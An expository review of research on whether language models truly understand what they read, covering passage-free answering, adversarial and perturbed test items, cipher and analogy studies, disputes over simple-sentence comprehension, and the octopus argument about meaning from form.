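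A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed three checks, including one for whether it mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but the researchers still treat it as tentative evidence. They also cannot exclude contamination, though no guessed question was identical to the original. If they are right, accuracy without the passage cannot by itself show whether the benchmark is badly written or the model is resourceful. In either case, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model understood the passage.

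Success without the passage also doesn't show that a model ignores the passage when it has one. The model in the worked example may have read all 100 passages carefully, including the 60 it didn't need. Its correct answers to those 60 questions aren't evidence either way, because it would have given the same answers without the passages. Only the other 40 questions provide evidence of reading, and the model did well on them.

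Researchers can still use questions that a model can answer without the passage if they change the passage to contradict what the model learned in training. If the penguin in the story eats bread and the model still answers "fish", it has relied on its training rather than the story.

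## Tests that change the text and check whether answers stay consistent

Researchers test how a model uses a passage by altering the text and asking the question again. The answer should change if the alteration affects what the answer depends on, and stay the same if only the wording is different.

### Changing the meaning or only the surface

Suppose a tester shows readers this passage and asks who had the bicycle on Wednesday: "Nora lent Tom her bicycle on Monday. The bicycle came back on Thursday with a flat tyre." A reader who understands the passage says Tom, but so does a reader who always picks the second name. The tester can tell them apart by changing the first sentence to "Tom borrowed Nora's bicycle on Monday", because the correct answer is still Tom but the second reader now says Nora.

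| First sentence | What has changed | Correct answer | Second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora lent Tom her bicycle on Monday. | Nothing | Tom | Tom |
| Nora borrowed Tom's bicycle on Monday. | The meaning | Nora | Tom |
| Tom borrowed Nora's bicycle on Monday. | Only the wording | Tom | Nora |
| Nora lent Tom her bicycle on Monday, and Sam rode a scooter on Wednesday. | An irrelevant addition | Tom | Tom |

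The reader who picks the second name fails when the meaning changes and when only the wording changes, but still answers correctly when the sentence about Sam is added. That sentence would catch a reader who picks the name nearest to "Wednesday". Each change tests for particular shortcuts, so a good score rules out only those shortcuts.

The scoring method also matters. The reader who picks the second name scores 50 per cent across the original passage and the version with the changed meaning, which could be mistaken for partial understanding. If the tester gives credit only when both answers are right, this reader scores zero.

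### Shortcuts in early reading systems

The first large test of this kind used SQuAD, the benchmark in which a model has to copy its answers from the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. In one passage, Nikola Tesla left for Prague in 1880, and the question was which city he moved to that year. The added sentence was about Tadakatsu, who moved to Chicago in 1881. A program drafted these sentences by changing names, numbers and other words in the question and inserting a false answer, and online workers corrected the grammar.

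The average score of 16 reading programs fell from 75 to 36 out of 100 when researchers added a sentence to the text. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers tried up to five sentences on each program and kept the most damaging one. With one sentence chosen at random, the programs averaged about 47. People's scores fell only from 93 to 89 under the same conditions, so the added sentences were not especially confusing in themselves. The programs had apparently learned to look for a sentence that shared words with the question.

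Kaushik and Lipton's network could answer almost none of the SQuAD questions without the passages. So a benchmark can require the passage and still give high scores to models that use it superficially.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a similar shortcut in natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that programs labelled the second sentence as following from the first whenever it used only words from the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". In the benchmark used to train the programs, 2,158 items supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

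The researchers generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer for half of them. The four programs were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, they were right less than 10 per cent of the time in most cases, although guessing would have been right half the time. The best of the four was BERT, a language model from 2018 that had scored 84 per cent on the ordinary benchmark. It was wrong on every pair in which the two people swapped roles, as the doctors and the lawyer do. Scores this far below chance are stronger evidence of a shortcut than scores at chance would be, because a program that guessed would sometimes be right, while one that followed the wrong rule would keep getting these pairs wrong.

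The new items were hard for some people too. Online workers got only 76 per cent of a sample right, though three linguists got 97 per cent. But the workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75 per cent) or not (77 per cent), so they evidently weren't using the programs' shortcut.

Most of the programs did very well on the test after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items of the same types to the training data, an increase of only about 8 per cent. The programs had learned something broader than the specific item types, but not a fully general rule. When the researchers left some types out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them well and failed others completely. Other research had already found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but its original training on the benchmark had done little to make it use that ability.

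Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, balanced a test so that a set of shortcuts no longer helped. A program receives a claim and a reason and picks the statement that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

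BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent average of people without training in the task. Yet BERT reached 71 per cent when it was given only the two candidate statements, without the claim or the reason. The word "not" was one clue in the statements, because when it appeared in only one of them, that statement was correct 61 per cent of the time.

Niven and Kao then paired every item with a copy that reversed the claim. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct link is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each link is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer indicates whether it is correct. BERT's best run fell to 53 per cent and its average to 50, the score expected from guessing.

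"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concludes that BERT learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is fair for what BERT learned from this benchmark, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, but the benchmark had only 1,210 training items, and in a quarter of the runs BERT failed to learn even the original task properly. The result is much weaker evidence about what a model with more training could do.

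### Likely and unlikely answers

Those early programs learned their shortcuts from the benchmarks that researchers trained them on. Chatbots learn from all kinds of text, so it is harder to guess which shortcuts to look for. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next token should be better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

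One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". The same rule deciphers every message, however odd the message is. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly deciphered 51 per cent of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13 per cent of those that were unlikely strings of words.

The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines how well each possible message fits the cipher text with how likely the message was to begin with:

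P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the middle term would be zero for every message but the right one, and the likelihood of the message would make no difference. That likelihood can matter when the model is slightly unsure of the letters. Suppose that, judging by the letters alone, "chanted" is nine times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of "changed", the wrong word. GPT-4 made this mistake, turning a sentence about names that people chanted for security reasons into one about names that people changed.

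GPT-4 was also much better at common versions of a task. It deciphered at least half of the messages when each letter had been moved 1, 3 or 13 places along the alphabet, the three versions that appear most often online. For every other distance, it got less than 3 per cent right, although a person who can count back 13 letters can use the same method for any distance.

To check that these tests were fair to models that process tokens rather than letters, McCoy and colleagues gave the models a spelling test, which showed that they could spell their tokens. A more serious gap is that nobody gave the ciphers to people. The least likely messages were scrambled sentences, and people also find unusual sentences harder to process. The researchers accept that they cannot say how far models differ from people without testing both. They claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others,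 not that models cannot do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores considerably, though likely messages remained easier.

Later in 2024, many of the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the model deciphered 92 per cent of the most likely messages and 47 per cent of the least likely. It did almost as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had on the most likely, but the difference between its two scores was no smaller than GPT-4's.

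The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For instance, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. But it used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms, so near-perfect scores can hide a remaining difficulty. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model again did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at the usual order.

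### New alphabets, names and numbers

The cipher tests don't show whether people would have had the same trouble. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults alongside four language models from 2024. Each puzzle showed a change to some letters, and the task was to make the same change to others. For example, if "a b" becomes "a c", then "g h" should become "g i".

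Everyone attempted five puzzles in the ordinary Latin alphabet, then five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols in a fixed order. The rules stayed the same, and the people and the models could always see the alphabet in order. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Who solved the puzzles | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
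| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion connections) | 60 | 39 | 14 |

In the Latin alphabet, three of the models did better than the children. With symbols, all four models did worse, while the children's scores hardly changed. A tester who used only Latin letters would have concluded that GPT-4o solves these puzzles about as well as an adult.

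Some models had trouble identifying which character came before or after another in the new alphabets, which would make the puzzles harder even for a model that understood the rules. But Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so its difficulty seems to be with using the order within a puzzle.

Some of the answers that Stevenson and colleagues marked wrong still followed a defensible rule. If "a b" becomes "a c", for example, the rule could be to change the last letter to "c", which turns "g h" into "g c". Between 5 and 21 per cent of each model's answers followed a literal rule of this kind, while people's answers almost never did.

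The conditions also differed in that people saw Greek letters, whereas the models received the letters' names, such as "alpha", and a worked example that people did not get. More importantly, the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models had no room to work through a puzzle before answering, while the children could take their time. This task demand may have lowered the models' scores, probably more so with an unfamiliar alphabet. Stevenson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 could handle new alphabets when it wrote and ran computer code. They reply that children solve the puzzles very differently, which is true but concerns how a model reaches the answer rather than whether it can.

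School mathematics problems allow a similar test with ordinary sentences. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same method of solution. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the original problems in training.

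The models' scores also varied across the 50 sets of 100 problems. One small model scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and another scored about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since they would not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack the statistics to support their conclusions, and a version published elsewhere names this study as its example. Chance alone can produce differences of this size. If a pupil has an 80 per cent chance of solving any problem, their scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically differ by about 18 points. Variation of 12 or 15 points therefore shows only that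 a model makes mistakes, which is already clear from its average score.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered the worst-affected model's score by more than 65 per cent, and even o1-preview did significantly worse.

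Some pupils might subtract the five kiwis too, because school problems rarely include unneeded numbers. The researchers did not test pupils, so they cannot show how much of the drop is specific to models. But they gave two small models eight solved examples in which the right answer ignored a similar remark, and neither improved. This makes it less likely that those two models had merely misjudged what the tester wanted.

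These results are for models from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post about the frontier models of 2026, objects that people still commonly cite the study despite this progress.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

Researchers can also keep the idea the same and change what they ask the model to do with it. A person who correctly explains what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams depend on regularities like this. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about an idea, but a few can be enough because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one well-chosen question will reveal it.

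Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the idea. A keystone is a valid test for models only if models misunderstand ideas in the same ways that people do. If a model can be wrong in ways that no person would be, it can answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail other questions about the same idea. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors to the Russian countryside. It is a problem of construct validity, because a test may measure understanding in people and something else in models.

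They asked seven models to define 32 ideas from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the ideas they had defined correctly:

- **Recognising examples:** The reported failure rate was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. Since guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right, the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time.
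- **Producing examples:** They failed 40 per cent of the time, for instance when they had to write a poem with a given rhyme scheme.
- **Editing examples:** They again failed 40 per cent of the time, for instance when they had to complete a haiku with a missing part.

The models were therefore right more often than not, but much less often than you would expect from their definitions. What this shows depends on how well people would do on the same tasks. Students often recite definitions that they cannot apply, and some of the tasks were matters of judgement, such as whether a post on an internet forum shows a particular psychological bias. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the idea would make, but they did not measure how often people who define an idea correctly fail to apply it.

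They partly answer the objection about definitions with a stricter test. When they counted only ideas that a model had both defined correctly and recognised correctly in several examples, its success on further examples improved only modestly.

Another of their tests needs no answer key. A model writes an example of an idea, or something that is deliberately not an example, and then judges in a separate conversation whether the text is an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model trained to reason, did so less than 2 per cent of the time, so this inconsistency had nearly disappeared by early 2025. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model with the wrong idea of a haiku could write incorrect haiku and judge them correct every time.

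In a broader version of the test, the models wrote new questions about ideas from a general-knowledge benchmark, answered them and then marked their own answers. On this version, o3-mini did slightly worse than average. In one case, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. But the models also had to write some slightly wrong answers on purpose. If one of these was actually right and the model marked it as right, the researchers would count a failure of understanding, even though the model had marked the answer correctly and had failed only to write a wrong one.

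### What a drop in score proves

A drop in score can show that a model relies on a shortcut without showing that it relies on nothing else. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of a set of two-option questions right. The tester then alters every question so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the score falls to 60 per cent. Let S be the share of questions that the model answers by the shortcut, G the share that it guesses, and U the share that it gets right both times by some other means:

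U + S + G = 1

U + S + G/2 = 0.90

U + G/2 = 0.60

The shortcut accounts for 30 per cent of the questions (S = 0.30) and guessing for another 20 per cent (G = 0.20). The model gets the remaining half (U = 0.50) right even when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. It may have understood those questions or used another shortcut that the tester did not change.

People who understand a language also use shortcuts when reading it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen describe an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. The sentence means only that Jerry played while the violin gathered dust, but it contains the exact words "Jerry played the violin". This mistake does not show that the readers don't understand English.

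The calculation also assumes that the altered questions are no harder than the originals apart from the shortcut. The best check is to test people on both versions. If people also lose 20 points, much of the model's 30-point drop may come from harder questions. If they lose only three, as they did with Jia and Liang's randomly chosen sentences, added difficulty can explain very little of the drop. A tester should also compare the kinds of mistake, since a model and a group of people can get the same score but fail on different items.

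Even when a shortcut causes the entire drop in a model's score, the model may still have the ability being tested. BERT could distinguish subjects from objects but did not use that distinction until its training rewarded it. Different instructions, or room to work through the problem, may reveal an ability that the original test missed. The failure still matters to people who rely on the model in practice, because a model that can read a contract correctly but usually follows a shortcut will usually give the shortcut's answer.

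A score that stays high after the text is altered is good evidence that the model is not relying on the shortcut being tested, provided that the alteration was new to the model. Once researchers publish a test, developers can train on similar items, so passing an old test is weaker evidence than passing a new one. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen turned failing scores into passing ones by adding only 8 per cent more training data.

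## The dispute over whether models understand simple sentences

Seven models gave wrong and inconsistent answers about sentences that look easy, and researchers disagree about whether the fault lay with the models or the test. This dispute is about how to explain bad scores, whereas researchers use altered texts to check whether good scores come from shortcuts.

### Forty questions about who did what

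In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Dentella and colleagues asked language models 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts. Each text named three or five people and used common verbs such as "cook" and "hug", with no pronouns or negatives. The right answer was yes for half the questions, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Text | Question | Expected answer |
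|---|---|---|
| John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. | Did Mary deceive Lucy? | Yes |
| Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly. | Was Molly kissed? | No |
| Bob kissed Donna and Barbara kissed Peter. Donna was hugged by Alice. | Was Alice hugged? | No |

In an earlier paper, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), some of the same researchers reported that models asked whether sentences were grammatical were often wrong and tended to answer yes. Critics replied that judging grammar is a different skill from using language. The new test avoided that objection because it used questions about texts, which chatbots answer all the time.

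The models were the winter 2023–24 versions of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Bard, Falcon, Mixtral and Gemini. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word. The researchers also tested 400 English speakers, half in each format. Each person answered 20 of the questions three times, with the text and question on the screen together.

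The researchers counted a question as stable if all three replies agreed. A model that always answers yes is stable on every question but right on only half of them. A model that answers at random gives three matching replies to about a quarter of the questions.

The table converts the study's statistical estimates into percentages for a typical person and a typical model.

| | Accuracy, any length | Accuracy, one word | Stability, any length | Stability, one word |
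|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Models | 44% | 69% | 71% | 80% |

Across both formats, ChatGPT-4 answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly, Llama 2 and Falcon each answered 66 per cent correctly, and Bard did worse than guessing. Gemini gave the same answer all three times to 80 per cent of the questions, but that answer was often wrong.

### From wrong answers to a missing ability

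Dentella and colleagues argue that if models knew a language as people do, they should be able to use that knowledge on familiar words in simple sentences and give the same answer each time. The models did neither reliably. Distraction, limited memory and differences of interpretation can explain people's mistakes, but the researchers see no comparable explanation for the models' mistakes. They conclude that the models lack a real understanding of language and only approximate its surface statistics. They suggest that the models may have no operation for combining word meanings according to a sentence's grammar.

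The researchers also argue that the models make some mistakes no person would make. In one text, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. When the researchers asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini's answer was that it was impossible to say without more information, such as what John was reading.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from unreliable answers that the models lack an operation. The test recorded only answers, so it could not show what produced them. The researchers' case against the best model, ChatGPT-4, is also weaker than it looks. They point out that it made some mistakes while 51 people made none, but this compares the best of seven models with the best of 400 people, and a perfect score required 240 correct replies from a model but only 60 from a person.

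### New human data

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) replied in a preprint, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. Its final version is Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*. They argue that the original study overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated that of the models.

A later study gave the same questions to 120 new people. Half saw each text and its question on one page, as in the original study, and got 85 per cent right. The other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared, and got 73 per cent right. With one-word answers, Falcon had scored 76 per cent and GPT-4 81 per cent, so both models did better than the people who could not reread.

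Even the people who could reread scored lower than those in the original study, whose plain average was about 90 per cent. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the difference to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they believe the original average included. Dentella and colleagues state that they left the checks out. The checks made up only 5 per cent of the trials, so even if everyone got them right, removing them would lower an average of 90 per cent to about 89.5, not to 85. Practice is another possible reason, since the original participants saw every question three times, but nobody has tested this.

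Rakshit and colleagues also tested two newer OpenAI models, o1-mini and GPT-5, which work through a problem before they answer. Both got every question right in all three runs, so their answers were also stable. The researchers used the original questions, which were already public, so contamination could have helped. But contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the perfect scores, because GPT-4 had already got more than 80 per cent right in 2023, and the newer models also reason before answering.

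### Answers that may not be wrong

Two-fifths of the questions involve kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, it is reasonable to think Alice kissed her back, but the expected answer to "Was Mary kissed?" is no unless the text says she was. People in both studies made more mistakes on these questions than on the others, and so did Bard and Gemini. Dentella and colleagues mention that some people might take "kiss" as mutual and answer yes, but they treat that answer as a difference of interpretation when people give it and as an error when models do.

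This objection explains only some of the models' mistakes. Assuming that a kiss was mutual can lead a model to answer yes when the correct answer is no, but it cannot explain why Gemini failed to conclude that John had read to Franck. A model can also give a defensible answer without a defensible reason. Rakshit and colleagues cite a reply in which Mixtral said that Mary was kissed, though in the text she only kisses others. Mixtral inferred this from Mary taking part in kissing, which ignores the distinction the question tests. Its explanation never mentioned that a kiss might be returned.

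Scoring the longer replies was also a problem, because someone had to decide whether each was right. In one case Falcon correctly answered that Molly had laughed at Andrew, but the original coders marked it wrong. For the preprint, Goldberg and colleagues rescored the replies themselves and judged that a quarter of the marks were ungenerous or mistaken. The final version has stronger evidence because 350 outsiders judged the replies, at least five for each text and question. The researchers overturned a mark only if at least 80 per cent of the judges disagreed with it.

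Of the 840 replies, the judges accepted 191 that the original coders had marked wrong and rejected 54 that the coders had marked right. The net gain of 137 replies would raise the models' accuracy by about 16 percentage points, from roughly 44 to 60 per cent. Even after this large correction, the models would still be far behind people. The new marks are also open to doubt, because for more than a third of the replies the judges did not agree enough to confirm or overturn the original mark.

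### How a test can hide what a model knows

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, extend the idea of task demands from children to models. They distinguish these demands from a test's difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas putting the sums into a story adds a reading demand.

They compared tests of the same ability with higher and lower demands, using 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion connections:

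- **Writing or choosing an answer:** A model either had to write the solution to a puzzle, or the researchers checked which of several given solutions it found most probable.
- **Answering a question about language or just predicting text:** In one test, the researchers asked the model whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" was more grammatical. In the other, they asked nothing and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences.

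The models generally did better when the demands were lower. The difference tended to be greater for smaller models, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested. One model also showed its abilities earlier in training when the tests had lower demands. A weak model may therefore have abilities that don't show in its written answers.

Guessing could explain part of this pattern. A model guessing at random will choose the right one of two answers half the time but will almost never write the right answer itself, so it would seem to have a hidden ability when it has none. The grammar test is better evidence because both versions offer two choices, and guessing would get 50 per cent on each.

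Rakshit and colleagues used the low-demand method on Llama 2. They added "Yes" or "No" to the end of each text and question and compared the probabilities of the two words. The right answer was more probable for all 40 questions, although only 66 per cent of the model's typed answers had been right. Guessing would get all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts, so the model had information that its typed answers often did not reflect.

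An invented case shows how that can happen. Suppose the right answer is yes, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. A tester who compares the two will always mark the model correct. But chatbots often choose among probable words partly at random. If this one chooses in proportion to the probabilities, it will type the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the chance of three matching replies is

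0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37

The same network then scores 100 per cent by one method and 70 per cent by the other, and looks very unstable.

Rakshit and colleagues suggest another reason the models changed their answers. The replies indicate that the models had access to earlier questions from the same session. In ordinary conversation, someone who repeats a question often thinks the first answer was wrong, so repetition may make a model more likely to change its answer. The people in the original study also saw repeated questions, but they probably realised that a computer was presenting them automatically.

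### Which comparison is fair

The results so far depend heavily on how people and models took the test.

| Who answered | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | Text visible, each question three times | About 90% |
| People, new study | Text visible | 85% |
| People, new study | Text removed before the question | 73% |
| GPT-4 | One-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon | One-word answers | 76% |
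| Llama 2 | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" compared | 100% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | Reasoning before answering | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues think models should be compared with the people who could not reread. They argue that people who can go back and search the text are solving a puzzle. People usually take in language in order, without a chance to replay it, and some models' predictions are related to how long people spend on each word.

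But a model can use the whole text while it answers, as the researchers acknowledge. Taking the text away from people therefore tests their memory but not the model's. Someone might understand every sentence about five people and still forget who hugged whom. Letting both use the text is a fairer way to compare their understanding. With the text available, people did better than all seven original models, although their lead over GPT-4 was fewer than two questions out of 40.

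Time to think also matters. A person can work out the answer before pressing a key, while an ordinary model told to reply in one word has to answer immediately. Models that can reason first are therefore the closest match to people with the text in front of them, and those models got everything right.

The best scoring method depends on what the tester wants to know. The probabilities are better evidence of what Llama 2 had learned. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often its typed answers are correct, because its users won't see the probabilities.

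### Judging pairs of nouns

Another benchmark, *The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023), uses even shorter texts. It asks models to rate how much sense 1,768 pairs of nouns make, from 0 (no sense) to 4 (complete sense). "Beach ball" makes sense and "ball beach" does not, but both are grammatical because English allows one noun before another. To tell them apart, a reader has to know how the two ideas fit together. For example, a mountain stream is on a mountain, but an army knife need not be in an army.

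The human ratings came from 150 people tested by Graves, Binder and Seidenberg for *Noun–noun combination* (2012). The researchers made most of the meaningless pairs by reversing meaningful ones. Riccardi and Desai then removed pairs with middling ratings.

A model's rating counted as a failure if there was less than a 5 per cent chance that a person would give it. GPT-4 failed on 23 per cent of the pairs, Bard on 43 per cent and GPT-3.5 on 49 per cent. This rule is strict where people agree closely. If nearly everyone rates a pair 0, a model that rates it 1 can fail, even though a 1 also means the pair is close to nonsense.

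In a simpler version, the models only had to judge whether each pair made sense. GPT-3.5 accepted about three-quarters of the meaningless pairs. GPT-4 rejected about 87 per cent of them and accepted about 75 per cent of the meaningful ones, by rates calculated from the published statistics. On the pairs people agreed about most, its accuracy averaged about 90 per cent across the two kinds. Riccardi and Desai judge this significantly worse than human performance, but their standard was the average of many people's ratings. They did not give people the yes-or-no version, so it is unclear how often an individual would have differed from that average.

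The final study used newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and again found that they did worse than people. In the University of South Carolina's *A penny for your bots* (2024), Desai suggests that models try to make sense of everything because their training includes few examples of nonsense. Riccardi and Desai's own paper contains the good objection that people rarely read nonsense either, yet they recognise it easily.

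In a 2025 article in the Sun Journal, one of the benchmark's creators describes the models as too creative and accepts that the test has no objectively right answers. A beach covered with balls could be a ball beach, even though English speakers do not use the phrase. A model that gives "ball beach" a high rating may understand both words and be judging whether the phrase could have a meaning, while people judge whether it already has one. This difference matters when an assistant should report that a message makes no sense, but it is weak evidence that the model does not know what the words mean. The explanation fits GPT-3.5 better than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which was more likely to reject a meaningful pair than to accept a meaningless one.

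### How much of the original claim survives

The claim that the models of 2023 were unreliable still holds. People who could see the text answered simple questions more accurately than nearly every model did in its typed replies, and rescoring did not remove the difference. This was a useful warning when developers were already promoting the same systems by citing exam results.

The claim that the models could not combine words into sentence meanings is much less secure. Llama 2 gave the right answer a higher probability every time, even in texts where the same people appeared both doing and receiving an action. It might have used a shortcut that works on these 40 questions, but Dentella and colleagues inferred from the wrong answers that the ability was missing, and the probabilities weaken that inference.

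Newer models show neither the low accuracy nor the instability. The original team has not published a direct response to the new human data. Its closest response is *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), in which Murphy, Leivada and colleagues return from comprehension to grammar. They tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and argue that more computing power alone will not give models a human-like ability to combine words.

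In one of their examples, o3-mini accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense as a comparison. People accept such sentences too. When Goldberg and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate "More people have been to Russia than I have" from 1 to 7, the average was 4.85, on the grammatical side of the scale. The participants' ratings contradicted the linguists' judgments on six of the seven sentences they saw.

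In another example, Murphy and colleagues invented a word, "glart", that could be a noun or a verb. They gave the model "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" with one or three extra "glarts" at the end, and it wrongly called both versions grammatical. It also misdescribed their structure in its explanations, so this does look like a real failure of grammatical analysis. But most people would also find this analysis very hard. The participants gave the similar "Dogs dogs dog dogs" an average rating of only 2.08, although linguists consider it grammatical. Sentences like these therefore cannot support the original claim that models fail where understanding is easy for people.

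## Whether language models form meanings from text

Some researchers argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however well it answers questions. Others reply that text carries much more meaning than the first group assumes. The two groups disagree partly about what "meaning" is and partly about what happens inside a model. Experiments can investigate the second question.

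### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the argument with a story. Two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in place of the other.

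At first the islander notices nothing wrong. When the islander describes a new catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus sends the kind of praise that usually follows such news. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with real bears and sticks. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe the problem by saying that the octopus could not even tell which object was a coconut.

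The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. For Bender and Koller, that is what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about the world.
2. A language model's training data contains only the form of language, such as the characters on a page.
3. Form alone does not reveal what it is related to.

If all three premises are true, a model cannot learn meaning from its training data, and more data of the same kind will not help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) traces the third premise to Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words.

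The octopus story is less convincing now than in 2020. Chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they trained on a lot of text about both, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. Bender and Koller could answer that a chatbot reproduces the form of good advice without its meaning. But then their argument no longer implies that the model will fail, and it depends entirely on the three premises.

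Merrill and colleagues studied the third premise mathematically. According to Xie and Alanwar, Merrill's group found that a learner can imitate an understanding of some languages from assertions in text alone, if expressions keep the same value wherever they appear. If the value can change with context, as it does for "here" or "she", there may be no procedure that works. These findings do not show whether text alone is enough for English.

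### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise. "Justice" has a meaning but does not refer to an object one could point to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing they were the same object.

Even a word for an ordinary object may get little of its meaning from the object. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People would still call it a stamp if someone bought it to have a letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role theory.

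If the theory is right, text is good evidence of meaning, because the people who wrote it were using these concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Gravity is not itself in the measurements, but it can be inferred from them because it affects how the moon moves.

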